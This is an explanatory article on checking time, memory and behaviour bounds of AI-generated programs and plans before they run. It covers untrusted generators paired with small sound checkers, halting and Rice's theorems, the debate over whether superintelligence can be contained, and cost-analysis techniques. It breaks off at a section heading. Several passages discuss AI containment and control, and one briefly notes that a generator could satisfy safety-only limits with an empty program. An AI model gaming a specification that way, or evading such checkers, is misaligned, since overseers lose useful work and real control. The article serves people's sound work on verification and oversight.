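# Verifying resource and behaviour bounds of AI-generated plans and programs

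## What is a bound on a generated program or plan, and when is it checked?

A bound on a program is a limit, stated in advance, that no permitted execution exceeds, such as two seconds or 64 kilobytes. Engineers who write software for airbags and anti-lock brakes work out such limits before the software goes into a car, because a correct answer that comes late is useless. AI systems now write a good deal of ordinary software. Danial (2026), in *TrustedCode*, cites reports that AI generates roughly 30% of Python contributions to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. AI systems also write plans for other machines to carry out. Someone who runs such programs or plans may want to know their worst case beforehand, and to refuse them if nobody can establish it.

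The generator is the AI system that produces a program, a plan or a policy. A program is text in a programming language, such as a routine that sorts a warehouse's orders by postcode. A plan is a sequence or branching structure of actions, written before any of them happens, such as driving to shelf 12 and picking up the box, or going on to shelf 14 if shelf 12 is empty. A policy is a function, often a neural network, that chooses the next action from the current observation, such as a robot controller that turns each camera image into a steering angle.

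*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from an agent's tools. But many agents built on language models choose each tool call only after receiving the result of the last one. Such an agent is running a policy, even if its developers call it a plan. No one can check its tenth action before the agent starts, because the agent hasn't chosen that action yet.

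Bounds on these outputs concern four things:

- Time: the routine returns within 40 milliseconds on this processor.
- Memory: the routine never holds more than 64 kilobytes at once.
- Energy: one delivery round draws at most 200 kilojoules from the robot's battery.
- Behaviour: the program never opens a network connection.

Time, memory and energy are quantities. A behaviour property specifies which actions or states may, must or must never occur, and in what order. Dantas and colleagues give the example that authentication must precede data access.

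A program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time it can take on given hardware over all permitted inputs. A time bound is any figure at or above the WCET. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues complain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that the WCET is often confused with estimates of it in the literature.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Behaviour properties that forbid something are proved differently from those that require something. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a *safety* property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. "The program never writes outside its own folder" is a safety property because nothing the program does later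 can undo a stray write. P is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lands in P. "The program eventually finishes" is a liveness property because, however long the program has been running, it might still finish at the next step. Someone watching a program run can therefore detect a violation of a safety property, but not of a liveness property.

Safety proofs rely on invariants, which are conditions that hold every time execution reaches a given point. Liveness proofs need a quantity that cannot decrease forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification usually needs both kinds of proof.

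A deadline turns termination from a liveness property into a safety property. If a program must finish within 1,000 steps and is still running at step 1,001, it has permanently violated the bound. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) argues that "eventually" is not very useful in practice, and that people care about getting a result within two seconds. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, formalized the shift from liveness to safety by defining both relative to a condition such as the progress of time. This condition matters because a missed two-second deadline can be observed only if the clock keeps advancing, whereas a step count advances as the program runs.

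A cost bound can also show that a program stops. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) proves for a small programming language that a program with a valid cost bound has no infinite execution if every loop test and every procedure call has a nonzero cost. Conversely, proofs that a program stops often contain a time bound, because they tend to count steps or loop passes.

*Hints and Principles* points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. A generator given only the limits "stay under 64 kilobytes" and "open no network connection" could produce an empty program. The specification therefore has to state formally both what the output must do and which limits it must keep. For example, "returns the sorted list within two seconds" rules out an empty program because it requires a sorted list.

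### Why testing is not enough

Consider a function that looks for the first free slot in a table of 1,000:

```python
def first_free(taken):      # taken: 1,000 True/False values
    i = 0
    while i < 1000 and taken[i]:
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

Suppose a tester runs the program on 10,000 tables, tossing a coin to decide whether each slot is taken. About half the runs stop without going round the loop at all. The longest run will probably go round about thirteen times, because thirteen taken slots in a row turn up about once in 8,000 tables. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, from the Hamburg University of Technology, describes the common next step of adding a safety margin of perhaps 20% to the largest measurement and treating the result as the worst case. That gives about sixteen passes, but a full table takes 1,000. Coin tosses produce a full table only once in 2<sup>1000</sup>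 tries, so more tests of the same kind would not help.

A thoughtful tester would try a full table, because this function's worst-case input is easy to identify. Wilhelm and colleagues write that the worst-case input is generally unknown and hard to derive. Measurements cover only some of the possible executions, so they tend to underestimate the WCET, although measurement was still the usual method in most of industry when their survey appeared. They acknowledge that measurement gives developers a feel for the common case.

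Static analysis derives facts about all executions of a program from its text, without running it. In `first_free`, the quantity 1000 − i starts at 1,000 and falls by one on every pass, and the loop test prevents another pass once that quantity reaches zero. The analysis can therefore show that the loop body runs at most 1,000 times, whatever the table holds, without having to identify the slowest input.

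An analysis is *sound* if it never reports a bound that some execution can exceed, given its stated assumptions. It is *complete* if it finds a bound whenever one exists. For an unrestricted programming language, no analysis that always returns an answer can be both, so people who need guarantees keep soundness and give up completeness. As a result, they reject some good programs. For example, if `i = i + 1` is replaced with `i = nxt[i]`, where every entry in the table `nxt` is a later index, the loop still ends within 1,000 passes. But an analysis that does not track the contents of `nxt` cannot establish this and reports no bound, so a checker that requires one rejects the program.

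A bound can be true but too high to be useful. Suppose the surrounding system always keeps one of the first 50 slots free. Then `first_free` never makes more than 49 passes, but an analysis of the function alone still gives a bound of 1,000, so the function is refused under a budget of 100 passes. Analysers leave out detail to make the problem manageable, and Wilhelm and colleagues say this lost information causes the gap between the reported bound and the real worst case. They judge a tool by whether its bounds are safe, meaning never below the real worst case, and tight, meaning close to it.

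Wrongly rejecting a program probably does less harm when a machine wrote it, because the generator can try again without a person having to rewrite the program. How often the second attempt succeeds is an empirical question.

### An untrusted generator and a small checker

A generator, which nobody needs to trust, writes a program or plan. A small program called the checker accepts or rejects it, and the machine runs only what the checker has accepted. This is called a generation-time check because it happens after the output is written and before it runs. Often the generator also supplies a certificate, which is data that lets the checker confirm a claimed bound without searching for it.

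The idea is older than language models. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a way for a computer to safely run machine code from an untrusted source. The code's consumer publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer checks the proof with a simple, fast validator and can then run the code repeatedly with no further checks. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this to an operating system's kernel, the most privileged software on a machine. Most attempts to tamper with the code or the proof make validation fail. Necula observes that in the few cases where validation still succeeds, the altered code is also safe, so the guarantee does not depend on who wrote the code.

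That is why people need not understand how the generator works. Nobody can inspect a large neural network and tell why it wrote a particular loop, but if the output is in a language the checker can analyse, and the checker is sound, an accepted bound holds even if the author was malicious. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) relies on this. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of the project's code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A person set the intent and reviewed the specifications, and a proof assistant or a verified checker determined whether the work was accepted. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents. It does not restrict how anyone builds the agent, but requires some or all of the agent's proposed actions to come with a short certificate that they meet an agreed condition.

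This arrangement moves trust to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted bound to be true. Necula's consumer must trust the validator and the soundness of its own policy. Dall'Olio reduces the trust needed in the validator by proving the checker correct in Lean 4, a proof assistant, so an error in the checker's logic would remain only if Lean failed to catch it. The specification always stays in the trusted base, because no checker can detect that someone wrote 200 when they meant 20.

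The trusted base can also grow almost unnoticed. In Danial's system, a language model translates Python code into WhyML, a language designed for proofs, and automated provers then work on the WhyML version. The machine runs the Python, so the proof covers the running program only if the model translated it faithfully. This puts a language model back inside the trusted base. Of the errors Danial observed, 20% were semantic or type-related. Semantic errors in translation are the dangerous ones, because a mistranslated program can still be provable.

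Opacity matters again when the generated program or plan contains a learned part. For example, a robot program might contain the line `while not path_clear(image): wait()`, where `path_clear` is a neural network. The loop is easy to read, but how often it repeats depends on what the network returns for images nobody has yet seen, and that depends on its weights. The time for one call is fairly easy to bound, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic per image. The number of calls is harder to bound, and any property that depends on the network's answers being right is harder to verify. When the whole policy is a network, there is no surrounding program logic for the checker to use.

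Dantas and colleagues sort the 38 studies in their survey by when verification takes place. Fifteen check before execution, and most of those need a finite workflow specified in advance. Eight check during execution, one action or a few at a time, which works for a policy but leaves later actions unchecked. Six analyse the record afterwards, too late to prevent harm, and the other nine have no defined moment. Checks can also run earlier, while the model is still writing the program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a harness that runs a static analyser after every line and rolls the code back when the analyser raises an alert. This steers the writing but does not replace a check of the finished program, because the absence of alerts from an analyser that only looks for known faults proves nothing.

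### What has to be settled before any check

A bound covers only *permitted* executions, so someone has to specify which executions are permitted, including the range of allowed inputs. If `first_free` took a table of any length n, its loop bound would be the formula n rather than a fixed number. Dall'Olio's certificates can state such bounds, linear or quadratic in a function's parameters. To turn one into a budget, someone must set a maximum n and ensure that the function never receives a larger table.

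A bound in seconds or joules depends on the hardware, while a bound on the number of passes is the same on any machine. Wilhelm and colleagues note that on modern processors the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the state left by earlier instructions. Dall'Olio's method gives each instruction a fixed weight. If an instruction's duration does not depend on what ran before, the weights can be times and the result is a time bound. Dall'Olio acknowledges that no such fixed weights exist in general for processors with caches or speculative execution.

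A bound also depends on what surrounds the program. All but one of the timing tools in Wilhelm and colleagues' survey assume that the program runs without interruption. Dall'Olio's proofs assume a contract for any library code that nobody has analysed, and if that contract is false, the bound may be false too. A plan depends on its surroundings even more, because its steps happen in the world. "Drive to shelf 12" takes at most 90 seconds only if nobody has left a pallet in the aisle, so whoever checks the plan needs a stated starting position and a stated worst case for every action.

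## How can bounds be demanded if no test decides halting for every program?

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program that never stops has no time bound, so the problem remains even after someone has settled the permitted inputs, the hardware and everything else a bound depends on. But Turing's result applies only to a checker that must answer correctly for every program, and doesn't rule out one that may decline to answer. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion, drawn by some authors, that nobody can guarantee much about what an AI system will do.

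### What the two theorems exclude

The halting theorem concerns a hypothetical function `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly returns whether p stops when it runs on x. No such function exists. To see why, suppose someone has written one. They could then write this:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass            # go round forever
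    return                  # otherwise stop at once
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns True for that case and stops if `halts` returns False, so `halts` is wrong either way. Every candidate for `halts` fails this way, but on a program that contains that candidate. A different analysis may give the right answer for the same program.

Henry Rice generalized the result in 1953. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) states his theorem for properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. A property is trivial if every computable function has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a nontrivial property, such as "returns the sorted list for every input", for every program.

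Fox points out that running time and memory use are a different matter, because they don't affect which output a program gives. A fast sorting program and a slow one compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not cover the difference between them. Time bounds are still hard. A fixed limit is decidable on paper: in 1,000 steps a program can read at most 1,000 bits of its input, so a checker could try every possible beginning. A limit that grows with the input is undecidable. Take any program p, with its input already written into it, and build this around it:

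```python
def probe(n):
    if stops_within(p, n):      # run p for n steps and see
        alarm(n)
```

Let `alarm(n)` run for 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Then `probe` takes time roughly proportional to n if p never stops, and exponential time for every large enough n if p stops. So a procedure that could tell, for every program, whether its running time stays below some multiple of n² could also tell whether p stops.

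### What they leave open

Both theorems are about procedures that correctly answer yes or no for every program. A checker that may also answer "unknown" is not such a procedure. It can give that answer for a program like `contrary` without being wrong or getting stuck.

Termination tools can already answer "unknown" when they cannot decide whether a program halts. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from an annual competition for verification tools. In that competition, a tool earns two points for correctly reporting that a program always ends and nothing for "unknown", but loses 32 points for reporting that a program ends when some input makes it run forever. A checker that guards a real machine refuses a program when the answer is "unknown". Exact resource use is also undecidable, even for loops that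 use only polynomial arithmetic on whole numbers, so Dall'Olio looks for sound upper bounds instead.

When a sound checker rejects a good program, the same function can usually be written another way, which the checker may accept. A generator can often do this by rewriting a loop with a counter that the checker can analyze.

### The Collatz loop, with and without a counter

This function halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1:

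```python
def passes(n):                  # n: a positive whole number
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

Starting from 6, the values run 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight passes. Starting from 27 takes 111 passes and reaches a high of 9,232. Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that the loop ends from every starting value. Computers have confirmed this for every start up to at least 2<sup>68</sup>, but no one has proved it. A sound checker that has to cover every positive n therefore has no bound to report, although the loop is three lines long and has ended in every test.

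Now change two lines:

```python
    while n != 1 and count < 1000:
    ...
    return count if n == 1 else None
```

The loop now ends within 1,000 passes, whether or not the conjecture is true. This is easy to prove because 1,000 − count falls by one on each pass and cannot fall forever, which makes it a ranking function.

A developer can bound any program in the same way, by giving the whole program one counter that drops at every loop pass and every function call, and stopping the program when the counter reaches zero. But the cap may be too low for the program to reach the right answer. Among starting values below one billion, 670,617,279 needs the most passes, at 986, so the capped function is correct for all of them, and anyone can confirm this by running each one once. For 9,780,657,630, however, it returns None, because that value needs 1,132 passes. No fixed cap is enough for every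 n, since 2<sup>1001</sup> alone takes 1,001 halvings. The cap could grow with n, but proving that a growing cap always sufficed would also prove the Collatz conjecture.

With a cap of zero, the function would also meet any sensible time bound, but it would be as useless as the empty program in the previous section.

### Finite memory

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Halting is decidable for every real computer because its memory is finite. A machine with M bits of memory, counting its registers and its place in the program, can be in at most 2<sup>M</sup> states. If it takes no further input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever. A checker could run it for 2<sup>M</sup> steps, and if it is still running after that, it has repeated a state and will never stop.

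The method is practical only for tiny memories. At a billion steps per second, a checker takes about four seconds to exhaust the states of four bytes of memory. Ten bytes have 2<sup>80</sup> states and take about 38 million years. For 64 kilobytes, a small memory even for an embedded controller, the number of states has 157,827 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) write in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one. The checker needs only about twice the memory, for a copy of the machine and a counter, but it takes too long to run. Melo and colleagues suggest 2<sup>80</sup> as a tractable limit, but a million checkers, each running a billion steps per second, would still need 38 years to reach it.

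Static analysis finds bounds without counting states. For `first_free`, the previous section's search for a free slot, this takes one subtraction, however large the table is.

### Languages in which every program ends

A developer can also use a total language, in which every program halts. The simplest total languages have no recursion, and their loops run a number of times that is fixed before they start. The proof assistant Coq allows recursion, but each call must work on a smaller piece of the argument, such as the rest of a list. In a discussion of the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a commenter says that a well-typed program in Coq or Idris always halts, so machines routinely produce proofs of halting. In Idris, this is true only of functions that also pass its totality check. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier takes a related approach and rejects small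 programs if it cannot show that they will end.

Proof that a program halts does not show that it will halt soon. A program made entirely of counted loops always halts, but it can need more passes than there are atoms in the Earth, so a time budget requires a separate calculation.

Total languages also have a price. Such a language cannot express its own interpreter, at least not one that takes any program's text and input as ordinary data. Suppose it could, and `interp(p, x)` returned the result of running p on x. Then this would be a program in the language too:

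```python
def d(p):
    return interp(p, p) + 1
```

If `d` runs on its own text, the result of `d(d)` has to be one more than itself, which is impossible for a number. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because `d(d)` runs forever. In a total language `d(d)` has to end, so `interp` cannot exist there. This is a worse loss than when a checker refuses one text, because no text in the language computes `interp`.

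Some functions that the total language can express need far longer programs there than in an ordinary language, and Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there is no computable limit on how much longer. One example is the function that runs every total-language program of up to a million characters on an input x and returns one more than the largest answer. In an ordinary language this takes a few pages, most of them an interpreter for the total language. No total-language program of up to a million characters can compute it, because its answer differs from the answer of every such program. The only obvious way to write it in the total language is to include all those programs, one after another. If the million is raised to 10<sup>100</sup>, the ordinary program grows by a few characters, while the total-language program must be longer than 10<sup>100</sup> characters.

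How much this matters depends on what the programs are for. These functions were constructed to prove a theorem, and few customers want them. Someone is more likely to ask a generator for an interpreter, such as a tool that runs users' scripts. A total language can usually express `interp(p, x, k)`, which stops after at most k steps. If the program has a two-second deadline, this limit is no real loss, since an unlimited interpreter could not run past the deadline either. It is less convenient for the developer, because someone has to choose k or find a termination argument that the language accepts.

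### The argument that containment is undecidable

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting theorem to a machine far more intelligent than people. They model the machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when R(D) would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether R(D) would harm humans.

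They then define a program HaltHarm(T, I), which runs an arbitrary program T on input I in isolation from the world and afterwards harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. A procedure that decided harm for every program would therefore also decide halting, so no such procedure exists.

The proof is correct, but it concerns all programs at once. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to one superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected to this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER grants that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but argues that people choose what to compute for reasons, and that an AI's designers could likewise build it not to run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds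 that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement.

A simpler reply works even if the machine does run arbitrary programs. The definition of "containable" requires the strategy to allow every harmless run. A guard that blocked whatever it could not prove harmless would protect people from HaltHarm, but it would also block some harmless runs, so it would not meet this definition. The theorem rules out a guard that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. With a cautious guard, all of those errors can be harmless runs that were blocked. The guard still needs a formal definition of harm, which nobody has, whereas a bound such as "stays under 64 kilobytes" is easy to formalize.

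Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted classes of programs, arguing that problems like epidemics and climate change demand unrestricted languages and the whole state of the world as input. They give no proof of this, and their claim concerns the machine rather than its output. Even if the machine itself is unrestricted, a health ministry could require it to deliver a vaccination schedule as a program in a restricted language, and then check that program.

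Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, but in the published 2021 version they limited this claim to "total containment" and conceded that an undecidable problem may be solvable case by case. Their example is the busy beaver, the machine with n states that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping. No procedure finds it for every n. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines remained that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof, checked in Coq, that the existing champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the true one. The six-state case is harder, and some six-state machines behave like Collatz loops.

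### Building only from systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can verify an arbitrary AI system, and propose building systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a feed-forward neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a finite stack of layers does too. Loops remove this guarantee. For example, a language model writes until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop that may also never end, so Melo and colleagues would put a counter on that loop too, just like `count < 1000`.

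This works for halting and for time, because a sequence takes at most the sum of the times of its parts. It is less reliable for behaviour, because a step that reads a private file and another that sends a message may each be harmless alone but leak the file together.

Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system always halts, its other properties become decidable, including its alignment, meaning whether every output is acceptable for its input. This is true if every input is exactly L bits long, because a checker can try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs, though Melo and colleagues admit that this is intractable. The claim is false if inputs can be any length. For example, if `alarm` deletes the user's files and then halts, the function `probe` above always halts, but whether it ever deletes anything depends on whether p stops, which no procedure can decide for every p.

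Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that finite, halting systems are decidable only one at a time. He argues that a system that rewrites itself becomes a different system, and that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This is a good objection to a certificate meant to last forever, but it has much less force if every rewritten version is treated as a new program that may not run until the checker accepts it. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code and similar methods as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. In this case, some safe rewrites will never run.

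Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a utility of U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees that the system eventually halts, but it guarantees only that continuing to run eventually scores badly, and a trained network may not maximise its score perfectly. A bound has to hold for every permitted execution, so the counter is still necessary.

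For behaviour, Melo and colleagues propose a filter in which a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer it accepts. Every output then passes the judge, for the same reason that the capped Collatz loop always stops. The drawback is also similar, since a system that gave the stock answer every time would pass too. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may make the system less accurate, and they expect writing the judge to be the main difficulty.

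## How is a worst-case cost derived from a program's text and certified?

An analyser gives each basic operation a cost and combines these costs by following the structure of the program. Alan Shaw published the rules for this in 1989, and so did Peter Puschner and Christian Koza:

- A sequence costs at most the sum of its steps.
- An if-statement costs at most its test plus the more expensive of its two branches.
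- A loop that makes at most K passes costs at most K times its test and body, plus one more test, because the test has to fail once before the loop ends.

Dall'Olio has proved these rules sound in Lean. They give a cost in units rather than seconds.

### A checksum by hand

This function computes a CRC-32 checksum, which lets the receiver of a data packet detect that bits changed on the way. It handles packets of up to 128 bytes and takes eight steps for each byte:

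```python
def crc32(data, n):             # n: number of bytes, 0 to 128
    crc = 0xFFFFFFFF
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        crc = crc ^ data[i]
        k = 0
        while k < 8:
            if crc & 1:
                crc = (crc >> 1) ^ 0xEDB88320
            else:
                crc = crc >> 1
            k = k + 1
        i = i + 1
    return crc ^ 0xFFFFFFFF
```

Count one unit for each operator, each assignment and each read from the packet, and work from the inside out:

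1. In the inner loop, the test `crc & 1` costs 1. The upper branch costs 3 and the lower one 2, so the rule takes 3. The line `k = k + 1` costs 2, which makes 6 for the body.
2. The inner loop makes 8 passes and costs 8 × (1 + 6) + 1 = 57.
3. The body of the outer loop costs 3 for mixing in the next byte, 1 for `k = 0`, 57 for the inner loop and 2 for `i = i + 1`, which makes 63.
4. The outer loop makes at most 128 passes and costs 128 × (1 + 63) + 1 = 8,193.
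5. The three remaining lines cost 1 each, so the whole function costs at most 8,196.

This bound is exact. Each byte in turn can be chosen to make `crc & 1` true at all eight steps, so some 128-byte packet reaches 8,196 units. *CROSSCHECK II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) reports 10,502 units for a similar function, under a cost model that also counts branches and calls.

Taking the maximum at each branch keeps the analysis small. A loop body with 20 if-statements in a row has over a million possible paths, but the analyser takes only 20 maxima. However, the bound may add up the resource use of branches that never run together. If one condition controls two if-statements, and the first uses more resources when the condition is true and the second when it is false, the bound includes both of the larger amounts.

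### Ranking functions and invariants

The calculation took the 8 and the 128 for granted. To justify them, the analyser needs a ranking function for each loop, such as 8 − k for the inner one. A ranking function V has to meet two conditions:

- Whenever the loop test holds, V is greater than zero.
- Each pass lowers V by at least some fixed amount d.

The loop then makes at most V/d passes, rounded up, where V is the starting value. If a loop starts with i = 0, tests `i < 13` and adds 2 to i on each pass, then 13 − i starts at 13 and falls by 2 each time, so the loop makes 7 passes.

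Often the conditions hold only in states that the loop can reach. Suppose a programmer writes the outer test of the checksum as `while i != n`. Then n − i still falls by one on each pass, but the test alone does not guarantee that it is positive. If i were 5 and n were 3, the loop would never stop. The proof also needs the invariant i ≤ n, which holds at the start because i is 0 and n is not negative. Each pass preserves it, because if i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then i + 1 ≤ n. With this invariant, n − i is at least 1 whenever the loop continues. Dall'Olio's tool generates simple candidate invariants of this kind and keeps the ones that a solver can prove.

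### How Farkas' lemma finds a ranking function

A person can spot n − i at once, but a tool has to search for it. It starts from a template, V = a·i + b·n + c, with unknown numbers a, b and c. The search is hard because both conditions must hold for every i and n, which is infinitely many cases.

Farkas' lemma removes the "for every". Over the rational numbers, if a set of linear inequalities has a solution, another linear inequality follows from the set exactly when we can derive it by multiplying each inequality in the set by a nonnegative number, adding the results, and loosening the constant term if needed.

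For the checksum's outer loop, the test `i < n` means n − i − 1 ≥ 0. A pass adds 1 to i, which changes V by a, so V falls by at least 1 only if a ≤ −1. V must also be at least 1 whenever the test holds. By the lemma, this is true exactly when there are numbers λ ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0 such that, for all i and n,

a·i + b·n + c − 1 = λ·(n − i − 1) + s

Two linear expressions agree everywhere only if their coefficients match, so a = −λ, b = λ and c − 1 = s − λ. These equations do not contain i or n, so a solver only has to find five numbers that satisfy a few linear constraints. One solution is λ = 1, s = 0, a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0, which gives V = n − i. The solver also finds the smallest upper bound on V at the start of the loop, which is 128 because i is 0 and n is at most 128.

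The constraints are linear only because the tool already has the loop test and the invariants. If the invariants' coefficients were also unknown, the constraints would contain products of unknowns, so tools usually guess the invariants first and then look for V.

Some loops have no linear ranking function, and others have one that gives a loose bound. A loop that halves a whole number, rounding down, until it reaches zero makes 10 passes when it starts from 1,000, but using the number itself as V gives a bound of 1,000. Dall'Olio adds a rule for such loops. If every pass divides a quantity by at least b, and the quantity is at least 1 whenever the loop continues, the number of passes is at most one more than log<sub>b</sub> of the quantity's starting value, rounded down. V can come from anywhere, even a language model's guess, because a checker can test the conditions afterwards.

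### A merge sort with a bound 64 times too high

A recursive function calls itself, so the analyser has to bound the number of calls. Dall'Olio looks for a quantity U that, for every call, is at least 1 plus the sum of U over the calls it makes directly. If the function finishes, it makes at most U calls in total.

A merge sort splits a list in two, sorts each part by calling itself, and merges the sorted parts. For a list of m elements, U = 2m − 1 is an upper bound on the number of calls. If the parts have a and b elements, the first call and the calls for both parts add up to at most 1 + (2a − 1) + (2b − 1) = 2(a + b) − 1, which equals U because a + b = m. Sorting a list of 256 elements takes at most 511 calls.

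Dall'Olio's tool gives this sort a bound of 3,148,271 units, which is 511 × 6,161. The tool assumes every call performs the largest merge, but only the outermost call merges all 256 elements. Two calls merge 128 each, four merge 64 each, and so on, while 256 of the 511 calls receive a single element and merge nothing. Each of the eight levels of merging moves 256 elements, for a total of 2,048, whereas the bound counts 511 × 256 = 130,816.

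A better analysis, which Dall'Olio does not attempt, would let the cost of a call depend on the length of its list. This gives the recurrence T(m) = 2·T(m/2) + c·m, whose solution grows like m·log m.

Nested loops can have the same problem. If an inner loop makes 100 passes the first time, 99 the next, and so on down to 1, it makes a total of 5,050 passes, but the loop rule counts 10,000. Dall'Olio's certificates can use the sum instead for two common patterns of this kind. This lowers the bound for the benchmark program `ludcmp` from 4,907 units to 3,474.

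*Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (Frontull, Meitinger and Moser, 2026) obtains a much tighter formula for a merge sort, 2 + 13.57·M·log M for a list of length M. RaML, an established static analyser for functional programs, finds no bound for the same program. The paper's tool, Compas, runs the program on symbols instead of values and follows every path the program can take on inputs up to a chosen size. It then fits a formula that is never below the observed costs. The guarantee covers only the sizes Compas has explored. A merge sort takes a different path for each ordering of its elements, and ten elements have 3,628,800 orderings, so the formula is an extrapolation for a list of 256.

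### Amortised analysis

Multiplying the worst case of one operation by the number of operations also overestimates the total when a slow operation is possible only after many fast ones. A standard example is a queue made of two stacks. A stack returns its newest item first, while a queue has to return its oldest.

```python
def put(q, x):
    q.back.append(x)

def take(q):                    # the queue is not empty
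    if not q.front:
        while q.back:
            q.front.append(q.back.pop())
    return q.front.pop()
```

Moving the items from one stack to the other reverses their order, so the oldest ends up on top. Each `append` or `pop` counts as one unit. A `take` that first moves m items uses 2m + 1 units. For 1,000 puts and 1,000 takes, assuming the worst case for every call gives a bound of 1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 2,001 = 2,002,000 units. The actual total is at most 4,000, because each item goes onto and comes off each stack once.

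Amortised analysis gets this figure by storing units, called potential, in the data. Each item in the back stack holds 2 units. The analysis charges each `put` 3 units, one for the `append` and two to store with the item. It charges each `take` 1 unit for its last `pop`, because the stored units cover all the moving. The total charge is 1,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 1 = 4,000 units. Since the store starts empty and never goes below zero, the operations cannot use more units than this total.

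That bound covers the whole sequence. A single `take` can still use 2,001 units, so the bound doesn't help a controller that has to finish every `take` by a deadline.

Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost automated the method in 2003 by attaching the potential to a program's types. *Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (Lian and Wang, 2025) illustrates it with a function that walks through a list, using 2 units on each element and 1 at the end. Let each element hold α units, and let the caller supply δ more. At the end of the list, the function needs δ ≥ 1. At an element, it has δ + α units, uses 2, and must have δ left for the rest of the list, so δ + α ≥ 2 + δ. A linear constraint solver finds α = 2 and δ = 1, giving a bound of 2n + 1 for a list of n elements.

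Lian and Wang extend the method to Rust. A Rust function can borrow a list, change it and give it back, so the list may hold a different amount of potential afterwards. When the loan starts, their tool, RaRust, introduces an unknown for the potential the list will hold when the loan ends. At the end of the loan, it requires the list to hold at least that much. RaRust relies on the Rust compiler to ensure that no other part of the program uses the list during the loan. It finds only linear bounds and does not support closures, generic types or code marked as unsafe.

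Exceptions are difficult to analyse because they exit a function partway through and jump to a handler elsewhere. Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026), in *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, give each handler a contract that fixes how much potential an exception must carry. One of their examples computes the distance from a point to each of n vectors. It uses one unit per coordinate, plus one unit for a handler that runs if the point has fewer coordinates than the vector. The handler runs only if some of the vector's coordinates are still unread, so the potential in those coordinates can cover the extra unit, whereas a simple analysis adds n units for the handler. Existing techniques could not analyse 14 of the 20 programs that Chu and colleagues tested.

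A high upper bound alone does not show whether the program is slow or the analysis is imprecise. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis*, derive lower and upper bounds in the same system. For a loop that spends 2 or 3 units on each of n list elements and 5 at the end, they prove that it uses at least 2n + 5 units and at most 3n + 5. If the budget is below 2n + 5, a more precise analysis cannot help, and the generator has to write a different program. Their checker verified lower bounds for all 19 test programs and upper bounds for 14, and the two bounds were equal for three. The checker needs type annotations from the user, which would be more work for a generator.

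### From a derivation to a certificate

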